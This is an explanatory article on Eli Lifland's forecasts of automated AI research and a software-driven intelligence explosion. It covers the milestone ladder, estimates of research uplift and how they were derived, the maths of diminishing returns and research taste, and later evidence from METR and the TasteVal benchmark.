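# Eli Lifland on automated AI research and software-driven intelligence explosions

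## What does Lifland mean by a software-driven intelligence explosion?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI software, the improved systems do the next round of research faster, and progress keeps accelerating without additional hardware. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* says that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might create dramatically more advanced ones within months, with the same computing power.

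Eli Lifland forecasts AI capabilities at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit directed by Daniel Kokotajlo, whose *About Us* page lists Lifland first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. He wrote the first draft of *AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in April 2025, and later focused on its forecasts of when AI would automate coding and how soon superintelligence would follow, as he told Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 podcast interview. In December 2025 he and his colleagues replaced those forecasts with the *AI Futures Model*, a simulation of AI progress whose settings visitors to its website can change.

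### Compute and software

Lifland divides the causes of AI progress into compute (computing power) and software. Software is everything that turns compute into capable AI: algorithms, data, and training methods.

An AI company uses its compute to train new models, run existing ones, and test research ideas in experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) sketched a typical month in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*. Most of the compute goes into one large training run. Teams of researchers share the rest, and each team tests its ideas in about one small run a week. Ideas that do well move up to bigger tests and eventually into the large run. The compute used to test ideas is called experiment compute, and much of the dispute over Lifland's argument is about how tightly it limits research.

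Forecasters use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, to put hardware and software on one scale. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its researchers then find methods that reach the same ability with a quarter as many, a fourfold rise in software efficiency. If the company uses 10²⁶ operations again with the new methods, its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁶, or 8 × 10²⁶ if it also doubles the operations. In a software-driven explosion, nearly all of the growth in effective compute comes from software efficiency.

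Kokotajlo and Lifland expect runaway progress in software before hardware because a company can use a better algorithm in its next training run almost at once, while a better chip design needs a long time in production before anyone owns enough of the chips to matter. This slightly overstates how fast software can improve, since training a new generation of AI can take months. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project added training time to its model, which made very fast takeoffs (the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence) less likely. Software improvements still take effect sooner, because new chips have to be made in factories before they can be used in training runs.

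### Coding and research taste

Lifland divides the skills needed for software research into coding and research taste. Coding covers implementing experiments and building the infrastructure they run on. Research taste covers choosing experiments, interpreting their results and setting the overall direction of the work. For example, a researcher with good taste might recognize that earlier results already answer a question, so a new experiment isn't needed.

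If a very fast explosion comes, Lifland expects most of it to come from taste, because experiment compute is limited. A company with enough chips for 100 experiments a month could still run only 100, even if perfect coders had them all ready on the first morning. Better coders could save some compute by catching bugs before a run or stopping a hopeless run early, but only up to a point. Lifland told AXRP that, if he remembered correctly, even unlimited coding labour speeds up software research only about 15 times in his model when taste and experiment compute stay fixed. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, and Lifland defines it so that a company with five times better taste gets five times as much value from the same experiment compute.

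Kokotajlo and Lifland use this point to answer a common objection, that the steps nobody has sped up limit how fast a process can go. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to shorten it, saving time on everything else could at most double the speed of research. But an AI that chose far better experiments would exceed that limit, because every hour of coding would go into something more valuable.

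### The milestones

Lifland and his colleagues measure progress through takeoff by a ladder of milestones, each of which compares an AI with human workers.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC), used in April 2025 | With 5% of the company's compute, run 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder |
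| Automated coder (AC), used since December 2025 | With 5% of the company's compute, do as much coding as the entire human staff would do without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Match the best human researcher in taste as well as coding, so that the company no longer needs human researchers |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
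| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best and the median professional, at virtually every cognitive task |

The "twice the gap" rule is more demanding than it sounds. The AI Futures Project measures the gap in standard deviations, a measure of spread. If a company's best researcher is three standard deviations above its median one, a SIAR is six above the best and nine above the median. On a bell curve, about one person in 10¹⁹ reaches that level, so to picture a SIAR, the reader has to imagine drawing researchers from a vast number of parallel Earths.

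AC, which replaced SC as the first milestone, is the weaker of the two. The change is easy to get backwards, as Filan did at first in the interview. Lifland explained that a company has an SC when it would be just as happy with the AI as with 30 copies of every human coder, all working 30 times faster. It has an AC when it would be just as happy with the AI as with its ordinary human coders, working without AI. For everyday use, the AI Futures Project has a blunter definition of AC: the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for software engineering. The revision that introduced AC also removed the thirtyfold speed and numbers from the definition of SAR.

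Lifland said only that the group switched for "various reasons", and the December 2025 post notes only that AC has the weaker efficiency requirement. The switch affects how to read the forecasts. Lifland's median date for SC was 2030 when *AI 2027* came out, and his median for AC in December 2025 was 2032. Because AC is the easier target, his timeline lengthened by more than the two years between those dates. Takeoff also now starts from a lower level of capability, so a count of years from AC covers more progress than a count from SC.

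### The argument in four premises

Lifland's case for taking a software-driven explosion seriously comes to this:

1. AI will automate coding, and then research taste.
2. Better taste draws more progress from the same experiments.
3. Taste can rise far above the level of the best humans.
4. The gains from better taste may outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Coding comes first because it is easier to teach. There is plenty of code to learn from, and a program can be scored by whether it passes its tests. Training depends on scores, and it is much harder to score whether a piece of research moved its field forward. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. They gave a 55% chance that it would lack skills that new training environments could teach, for instance by having an AI predict the results of experiments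 before they run. The other 30% went to a real scientific gap, such as a need for AI that learns from far less data. They thought humans working alone would probably close even that gap in years rather than decades, and pointed to the advances in game-playing AI over about ten years. The analogy is loose because research lacks the clear scoring that games have.

Better taste makes experiments more valuable almost by definition, so the argument depends heavily on how much more an AI could get out of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland start with researchers at AI companies, where the best seem to have much better taste than the typical ones, with no sign of the differences levelling off near the top. It would be a coincidence if the best person alive had the best taste possible. A thousand Earths would presumably produce someone better, and human brains cover only a small part of the range of possible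 minds, because an AI's designers can vary its size, architecture and way of learning. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than top humans at selecting experiments.

This is a decent argument that the ceiling is above human level, but it doesn't do much to show how far above. The two authors more or less concede this when they compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep the water gets miles from shore. Lifland also grants that taste has a limit somewhere and will eventually become a bottleneck, but he expects coding to reach that point much sooner.

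The argument depends most on the fourth premise. If only the other three held, AI would speed up research, perhaps greatly, but there might still be no explosion. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and each further gain in efficiency takes more work than the last. In Lifland's extreme case, an AI that could speed up today's research a million times over arrives when algorithms are already close to their limits, so it would achieve very little.

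Short of that extreme, the outcome depends on how fast AI's taste improves as AI becomes more capable and how fast new ideas become harder to find. If taste improves faster, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even with no new chips and no further gains in coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. Otherwise, the acceleration fades unless more compute arrives. Some runs of the December 2025 model end in a takeoff that takes months, and others end with the acceleration fading.

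There is little evidence to settle the question. Lifland told AXRP that the most important number for it is the speed at which AI improves at research taste, and that essentially nobody had studied this in public. A little evidence has appeared since. In the summer of 2026, his colleague Brendan Halstead reported in the AI Futures Project's forecast update that Anthropic's Opus 5 model had matched "expert humans" in preliminary taste tests by P-Zero Research. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves because of the same work. However, the tests use tasks with checkable answers, and taste matters most where nobody can check the answer for months.

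### How confident he is, and which forecasts are his

In the AXRP interview, Lifland estimated a median of about two years from automated coder to superintelligence, with an 80th percentile of about ten years, "or maybe a bit more". He called slower takeoffs plausible but less pressing, because people would have time to deal with them later.

Lifland's two-year forecast also depends on more than software. The April 2025 forecast held training compute fixed. In the model that replaced it, compute grows during takeoff, and Lifland shortens the resulting takeoff times further to allow for AI that automates chip design, chip production and the wider economy. So he could be right about a two-year takeoff even if software alone never caused an intelligence explosion.

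In the interview, Lifland put his median for AC at 2032 and for superintelligence at 2036, four years apart, although his median for the gap between them was two years. These figures are consistent because both the wait for AC and the takeoff after it have a long tail of slow outcomes, and the median of the sum of two such distributions is later than the sum of their medians. He recorded the interview before the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved his AC median from early 2032 to mid 2030, so the AC date was already out of date when the interview appeared. Since the summer of 2026, the group's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it.

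The numbers in the April 2025 takeoff forecast are mostly Kokotajlo's, though people often credit them to Lifland. The forecast has a median of about one year from superhuman coder to superintelligence, counting from March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the scenario. That is three years before Lifland's own median for that milestone. Lifland and Kokotajlo each chose some of the settings. They explain in a footnote that, so far as the forecast represents one person's view, it is closer to Kokotajlo's, though both found the overall distributions plausible. Journalists made the opposite mistake when the AI Futures Model first went online. Its front page showed results with Lifland's settings, journalists reported them as Kokotajlo's, and the group gave in and switched the page to Kokotajlo's settings.

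Lifland's own forecast differs from the model's result even when the model uses his settings. In December 2025, his settings gave a median of late 2030 for AC. He moved this to mid 2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He had made the same kind of correction to the *AI 2027* model, and by the end of 2025 he was glad he had.

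## How much does he think AI could speed up AI research?

Lifland measures AI's help to researchers as software R&D uplift, the number of weeks a company would need without AI to match the software progress it makes in one week with AI. At an uplift of 5, a year of research with AI produces as much progress as five years without it. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland called this the "AI R&D progress multiplier" and estimated it at 5 for a superhuman coder (SC), 25 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI).

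The definition compares two versions of the same company at the same moment, neither of which can add much compute, so it leaves out any later slowdown as ideas get harder to find. The version without AI can still run experiments on AI models and use them to generate training data, but no AI newer than 2024 can speed up its researchers' work. It has the staff a leading company would have had if past hiring trends had continued, because otherwise a company could raise its uplift by firing people.

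### Why coding 100 times faster gives only 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an SC, with its thirtyfold speed and numbers, makes the coding part of research about 100 times faster. The rest of the work speeds up much less, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next. Most of the gain therefore has to come from using the same compute better:

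| What changes with an SC | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| The company can put all its experiment compute behind its most valuable project for a while | 1.5x to 3x |
| Teams find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2x to 2x |
| Bugs and hopeless runs waste less compute | 1.2x to 2x |
| Each experiment tests more things at once | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| Copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.8x to 1x |

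The biggest factor is that an SC would let a company's best team make full use of the experiment compute. Suppose that team gets 20% of the compute. Giving it all the compute today might make it only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. An SC would have the next experiment ready almost as soon as the last one finished, so the team could go about five times faster.

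The factors multiply to 5.8x, with a 90% interval of 3.4x to 10x. Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded this down to 5x and called it "just a guess". An SC would also help a little with choosing experiments, which would raise the number. But they noticed that the same method gave an implausible answer for the next milestone, and they understate how serious a problem this is.

### Three estimates for a superhuman researcher

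For SAR, they first extended the list to include gains from AI that puts more thought into each research decision (2x to 8x), gains from AI that thinks better (1.5x to 5x), and further compute savings. They multiplied everything by the SC's 5x and got 417x. This felt too high to them, and they gave it little weight.

That seems right, but the 5x for SC comes only from the same kind of list. Guessing many factors separately and multiplying them probably overshoots, because the gains overlap. For example, if a team saves compute by shrinking an experiment, it can't save that same compute again by stopping the experiment early. In an earlier survey, AI company researchers estimated on average that a huge AI workforce would speed up progress about 5x when asked directly, but their guesses for the separate factors multiplied to about 14x. If the SC list overshoots by the same ratio, the real figure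 is closer to 2x than to 5x.

The second method starts with a thought experiment in which a digital copy who works 30 times faster replaces each person at the company, while the amount of compute stays the same. Each copy has one thirtieth as much compute per hour of its own working time, so it spends much of that time waiting for results.

To estimate how much waiting would slow research, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked AI safety researchers on Slack how fast their work would go with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% of current speed. They lowered this to 40% because they thought research at frontier companies needs more compute than the respondents' work does. They then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute and got 22%. Thirty times 22% is 6.6, which they rounded to 7x.

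The 22% is a small error and should be 26%. Their formula assumes that every tenfold cut in compute slows research in the same proportion. A thirtyfold cut is about 1.48 tenfold cuts, and 0.4 to the power 1.48 is 0.26, so the answer should be nearly 8x. The choice of 40% matters much more. If they had kept the 60% that people gave, the same formula would have produced 14x. Their guess about how far frontier research differs from safety research therefore roughly halves the estimate.

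Lifland would also raise the 7x, to about 10x, because AIs don't need to sleep. Kokotajlo preferred to leave it alone.

Three more steps turn the fast human copies into SARs:

1. The workforce becomes 30 times larger, which adds a factor of about 3. Extra researchers can watch experiments as they run, put more thought into each design, and pursue theory that needs little compute, but they help far less than extra speed does.
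2. Everyone becomes as good as the best researcher, which adds a factor of 2.5.
3. The SARs are mostly copies of one another and share blind spots, which multiplies the total by somewhere between 0.25 and 0.95, or roughly a half.

Together with the 7x, this gives 26x, with a 90% interval of 8x to 139x. With Lifland's 10x it would be about 37x.

The third method uses the direct question from the earlier survey. In March 2024 the surveyors asked five current or former employees of frontier AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of how much this would speed up overall AI progress ranged from 1.5x to 20x and averaged about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average because about half of AI progress comes from training compute, which the copies wouldn't speed up. They then multiplied by 2.5 for researcher quality and got 24x.

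They settled on 25x after two calculations gave 26x and 24x, which were closer than they had expected. This agreement supports the estimate less than it seems to, because both calculations use the same 2.5 and an error in it would move both results together. The third method's 90% interval is also wide, from 5x to 112x, and the second's is about as wide.

### What eight friends can tell a forecaster

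The 2.5 comes from a survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland ran between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4x beforehand, but the median answer was 6.25x. Because a real company already has some people better than the median, they credited SARs with half of that gain on a multiplicative scale, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

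The friends also estimated the gap for research taste alone, with a median of 3.25x, and the SIAR estimate depends almost entirely on this number. A SIAR is two such gaps above a SAR. Squaring 3.25 gives about 10, and multiplying the SAR's 25x by 10 gives 250x. Squaring also magnifies any error in the gap, so a true gap of 2x would make the SIAR's uplift 100x, while 5x would make it over 600x.

For ASI, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a further jump a little larger than the one from SAR to SIAR. That would multiply uplift by about 18, but they cut the multiplier to 8 to allow for diminishing returns and arrive at an uplift of 2,000x. The definition of uplift works less well at this level, because humans working alone might never make some of the discoveries an ASI would make, and for those the uplift is infinite. *AI 2027* has uplift reaching 1,000,000x by 2035, but says the story would be much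 the same if it stopped at 1,000x.

Their largest sample was a Twitter poll with 185 responses, but it asked about having ten times more compute, while the calculation required estimates for having less. The median answer was a speedup between 1.2x and 2x, towards the top of that range. The Slack group's median for the same question was only 1.18x, which is partly why Kokotajlo and Lifland thought its members' work needed unusually little compute. The 7x depends on a Slack question that got just six answers, ranging from 0.2x to 1x. Two of them came from one person, who answered separately for theory and experiments.

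Samples like these can support rough claims, such as that the best researchers are worth several typical ones, or that a tenfold cut in compute slows research by much less than tenfold, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish an uplift of 25x from one of 10x or 60x. Friends of the forecasters may well share their outlook, and no respondent had worked with colleagues who were 30 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland fairly describe the compute polls as "better than nothing".

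### How much AI helps now

More evidence exists for today's AI, although much of it is about coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the coding part of research. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) collected several estimates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had found a speedup of only 1.04x to 1.2x, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join the study. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup, with a geometric mean of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7x for research labour as a whole. After weighing these estimates, Kokotajlo settled on 2x for coding. The speedup of research as a whole is smaller, because AI has so far helped less with research taste and because experiments still have to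 wait for compute.

It has also become hard to test how research would go without AI, because the people who depend on it most are the least willing to give it up for an experiment. Surveying them is easier but not very reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and concluded that its staff survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are poorly calibrated about such questions. The 4x figure comes from a later survey, but people are unlikely to have become much better at judging their own speedup in two months.

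One way around this is to compare two AI models with each other. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. This is the gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 on a single task with a clear score, so the total gain over working without AI is still unknown.

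When the AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027* with reality in August 2026, it concluded that it had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025, when the scenario began.

### Extending the coding trend

Lifland and his colleagues also use coding uplift to forecast when the automated coder (AC) will arrive. They subtract 1 from the uplift, so that no help counts as zero, and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x, that the remainder would double every five months, and that AC would arrive when uplift reached 20x. The remainder would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028.

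The doubling time is the least certain of these inputs. Estimates from Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The part above 1x therefore grew 12-fold, which implies a doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newer model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of the long-term trend. They argue that staff probably exaggerate, but that this wouldn't affect the growth rate much unless the exaggeration has increased. However, the 1.25x was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4x was a geometric mean from a different survey, so some of the rise may come from the change in method.

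Lifland thinks the doubling time is longer than the surveys imply, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. That August, Lifland's overall median for AC was January 2030 and Kokotajlo's was November 2027. The authors tried to choose their inputs without looking at the resulting dates, but Lifland had already seen the simple model's results when he chose his.

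### The November surprise

Three months later these forecasts were out of date. METR had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when METR included other companies' models. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

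Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the estimated chance of reaching this speedup by November was below 4% even under Kokotajlo's settings. All of them, Lifland included, now expect SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The METR report was their biggest reason. Extending the trend in self-reported labour uplift would put SAR in mid-2028, later than most of their other methods suggest, even though they suspect the self-reports are too high.

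This 1.7x is for all AI progress, including the part that comes from bigger training runs, while Greenblatt's unrelated 1.7x was for researchers' labour. If software accounts for half of progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in 2025, software has to advance about 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast. That would be roughly half the 5x they expected from a superhuman coder.

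Researchers themselves would have to speed up even more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling overall progress would require software to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so her final estimate is perhaps 10x. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x.

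Cotra's figure is a strikingly close match, but it depends heavily on METR's doubling. METR got 1.4x when it included other companies' models, and the same steps starting from 1.4x give only about 3x before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. That result fits much better with the estimates from earlier in the year.

The 80% is also disputed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Anthropic could also have given its researchers more compute for experiments. A company whose researchers start working faster has good reason to buy them more. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then came to see experiment compute as a likely cause. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) accounts for this compute and puts AI's share of the acceleration below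 half. AI would then be speeding up overall progress by less than 1.5x, and software progress by less than about 2x.

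## Would the speedup keep growing without more chips?

Lifland used one method in April 2025 and another in December 2025 to work out whether faster research would outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. His central answer changed between the two.

### Human years divided by uplift

In the April 2025 method, each step between milestones is a fixed amount of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how many years a company's human researchers would need for the step without AI help or extra compute. They then divide by uplift, which rises during the step because the AI improves.

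| Step | Human-only years (median) | Uplift during the step | Simulated time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4, or none if the SC is already a SAR | 5x to 25x | About 4 months |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25x to 250x | About 4 months |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250x to 2,000x | About 2 months |

To get the 19 years for the middle step, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that by the time AI matches a company's median researcher, humans will have put in about 10 years of research at the 2025 pace, and that they would need 5 more to reach a SAR. Those 5 years would multiply total effort by 1.5. A SIAR is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so total effort has to grow by that factor twice more. That brings it to about 34 years (15 × 1.5 × 1.5), which is 19 more than the 15 already spent. Those 19 years would take nine months at an uplift of 25x and four weeks at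 250x. Uplift rises from 25x to 250x during the step, so the simulation gives just under four months.

The three medians add up to about nine or ten months, but long tails of slow outcomes raise the median for the whole takeoff to about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the "5 more years" is 1 to 25 years, and the same calculation converts this to 2.3 to 380 years for the next step. Their 80% range for the whole takeoff is three months to more than 70 years. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also expected the SAR-to-SIAR step to take longer, with a combined median of about a year.

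Lifland said on AXRP that the human-only years were probably the method's biggest weakness, because it's hard to know how to even ask people about them. No company has tried to build a superintelligent researcher with a fixed staff and supply of chips, so there is no track record.

### Four, two or 1.2

The 19-year figure also depends on an assumption about how quickly research gets harder. Forecasters express this as r, the number of times the value of an AI's research work doubles each time total research effort doubles. In the calculation above, effort grows by a factor of 1.5, or about 0.6 of a doubling. Kokotajlo and Lifland take the gap between the median and the best researcher to be about 5x, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives an r of about 4.

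The threshold for r is 1. Suppose AI does all the research, and an AI twice as good works twice as fast. If r is 1, each doubling needs twice as much research as the one before, and the AI does it in the same time. If r is 2, each doubling needs only 1.4 times as much research and takes 71% as long as the last. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half times the length of the first, so some limit outside the formula has to stop the process. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the explosion fades.

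Tom Davidson, who wrote *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* with Daniel Eth, has lower estimates. His best guess for r fell from 2 in 2022 to 1.2 by the spring of 2025. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which he wrote with Houlden, uses the same threshold. In that paper, r depends on how fast the easy improvements run out and how much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and returns can fall as software nears its limits. Even with the lower r, Davidson saw a 50% chance that full automation would compress three years of AI progress into one.

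The disagreement is mostly about what to count as progress. Davidson mainly looks at efficiency, meaning how much less compute 2025 algorithms need to match a 2015 AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland also want to count how much compute 2015 algorithms would need to match a 2025 AI, which could be far more, or even infinite. They compare it to chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the top engines. Davidson doubles his r to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling is too little.

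They're probably right that efficiency alone misses something. But nobody can run the old algorithms at the scale needed to check, so the size of the correction is a guess, and the estimate of 4 is less certain than it looks. If humans needed 10 more years to reach a SAR instead of 5, the same calculation would give an r of 2.3, close to Davidson's older figure. The AI Futures Project later reported that the simulation itself had used 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another.

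### A mistake in the companion model

Alongside the takeoff forecast, the group published a model of when the superhuman coder would arrive. That model mishandled diminishing returns by assuming that a 2x uplift would double the speed of software progress for as long as the uplift lasted. Lifland told AXRP that this assumption was simple and wrong.

A company with a 2x uplift goes twice as fast at first, but it reaches the harder problems sooner, so its progress slows again. With the settings Lifland later chose, permanently doubling research effort would eventually make software about nine times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. After that, software would improve at its old rate.

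The takeoff forecast avoided this mistake because its estimates of how many years humans alone would need already allowed for problems getting harder. The mistake mattered a lot in the coding forecast. The AI Futures Project fixed it and also lowered its estimates of how much AI helps before the superhuman coder arrives, partly because of a separate bug. Together, the two changes made the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder about two years later.

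### When better taste is enough

The December 2025 model has no human-only years. It uses a standard equation from the economics of growth, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also applies to software. In this equation, the further a field has advanced, the more effort it needs for the next percentage gain. If S stands for software efficiency, the part that matters here has three pieces:

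1. Research effort is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, which is roughly the number of experiments a company gets through.
2. S grows at a rate of S^(1−β) × effort, so its percentage growth rate is S^(−β) × effort.
3. Taste grows in proportion to S^m.

If the company had no new chips and nothing more to gain from faster coding, throughput would stay fixed and effort would grow as S^m. The percentage growth rate of software would then be proportional to S^m × S^(−β), or S^(m−β). If m is bigger than β, growth speeds up as software improves, which is the taste-only singularity. If m is smaller, growth slows down.

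m measures how much taste an AI gains from better software, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. In Lifland's median case, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. A tenfold gain in software efficiency would make an AI's taste about 1.8 times better, but the next tenfold gain would need about 2.1 times as much research. Because taste improves slightly less than the required research grows, each doubling of uplift takes 20% longer than the one before.

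The ratio of m to β plays the same role as r, and is about 0.8 here. Lifland's central estimate had fallen from well above both the threshold and Davidson's 1.2 to a little below the threshold and below Davidson's figure. The comparison with Davidson is loose because Davidson and Houlden convert everything into numbers of parallel workers, while the AI Futures Project considers taste a more natural unit.

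Lifland and his colleagues estimate β by starting the simulation around 2012 and choosing the value at which companies' actual research produces the software progress that followed. For m, they combine two estimates. One is the gap in taste between a median and a top researcher, which they set at 3.7x, mostly from surveys. The other is how fast AI crosses that gap. Nobody had measured this for research, so they looked at how fast AI had moved through the human range at other skills.

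The group attributes most of the change since April 2025 to the speed at which AI crosses the human range. Using this speed is an improvement on guessing human-only years, because someone could in principle measure it. But it was still weak evidence about research taste, since AI has crossed the human range at very different speeds in different fields, and it is unclear which of those fields research resembles.

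### From the model to Lifland's forecast

The inputs are so uncertain that the median case doesn't settle much. In 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings, m exceeds β and taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last. In 17%, the acceleration is at least as strong as in the *AI 2027* model. Compute also grows and coding improves in the simulations, so a run without a taste-only singularity can still reach superintelligence quickly.

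With these settings, the model gives a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI within one year and a 43% chance of doing so within three. Lifland's own figures are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware and the wider economy. He also expects a company with a vast AI workforce to move towards research that needs fewer experiments. He thinks any undiscovered mistakes in the model more likely mean that takeoff would be slower than it predicts, but he finds the reasons to expect a faster takeoff stronger.

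The jump from 43% to 60% mostly reflects futures in which taste alone doesn't cause a singularity and automated hardware makes up the difference. The 38% is therefore the relevant figure for what Lifland thought software could do by itself.

Kokotajlo wrote in December that he trusted the model less for takeoff than for timelines, and that working out how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than getting better evidence about the inputs. The next big correction changed how takeoff was modeled. In the summer of 2026, the group added training time, which slowed takeoff somewhat with both Lifland's and Kokotajlo's settings. Halstead suspected that the model was missing other such delays. In a quarter of his simulations, he now sets a minimum of six months between AC and an AI that matches top human experts at nearly everything.

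In the same August update, Lifland responded to the P-Zero Research results by raising the gap between median and top researchers from 3.7x to 4x and the crossing speed from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. Together, these changes raise m by about 16%. If everything else stayed as it was in December, m would be about 0.29, still just under β, and each doubling would take about 7% longer than the last. His median case is now close enough to the threshold that a small error in m or β would move it across.

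### Measuring research taste

Two months later, Jaffe and Sherburn published a direct measurement in *TasteVal* (2026). They are the researchers behind P-Zero, and the paper is almost certainly the finished version of the work that shifted Lifland's view in August, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The AI under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports back. The AI then decides what to try next. Every AI works with the same coding agent, so differences in coding skill don't affect the comparison. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. One sample task, which isn't in the benchmark, is to pick a tenth of a large collection of raw web text in nine languages so that a small language model trained on that tenth does as well as possible. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24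 human experts, gave each of the eight tasks to at least two of them, and compared the AIs with the best human attempt.

They measure taste by the chip time needed to reach a result. If the best expert needed 40 hours and an AI needs 20, the AI has a multiplier of 2x. This is close to how Lifland defines taste. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3x, with a 95% interval of 1.15x to 4.4x, while GPT-4 from 2023 scored 0.03x. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

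The same experiments show no sign of a speedup when Jaffe and Sherburn compare the quality of the final results and ignore how long they took. By that measure, the leading models' performance doubles only every 14.6 months, whereas the chip-time measure seems to show the acceleration a taste-only singularity would need. The two measures probably differ because scores flatten towards the end of an attempt, so an AI slightly better than the expert can pass the expert's final score many hours early. Chip time is the right unit for Lifland's equation, in which taste multiplies the value of experiments, but a measure based on it can double when results improve only modestly.

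Some parts of taste also lag behind. The best human experts first measured how much a score varied by chance and then ignored any smaller gain, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Lifland suggested on AXRP that someone test how well AIs predict the outcomes of experiments, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tried this and found steady improvement. On the current trend, AIs wouldn't close 90% of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction until October 2030.

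Of the 540 AI submissions classified, none contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Most of the experts and most of the stronger AI attempts combined known methods, so the tasks may not require invention within 40 hours of chip time.

A more serious worry is that the tasks are easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the multipliers of Opus 5.0 and the much weaker Opus 4.5 both fell by roughly half. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. But if messy problems reduce every model's taste by the same proportion, they don't change how fast taste grows, and m depends only on that growth.

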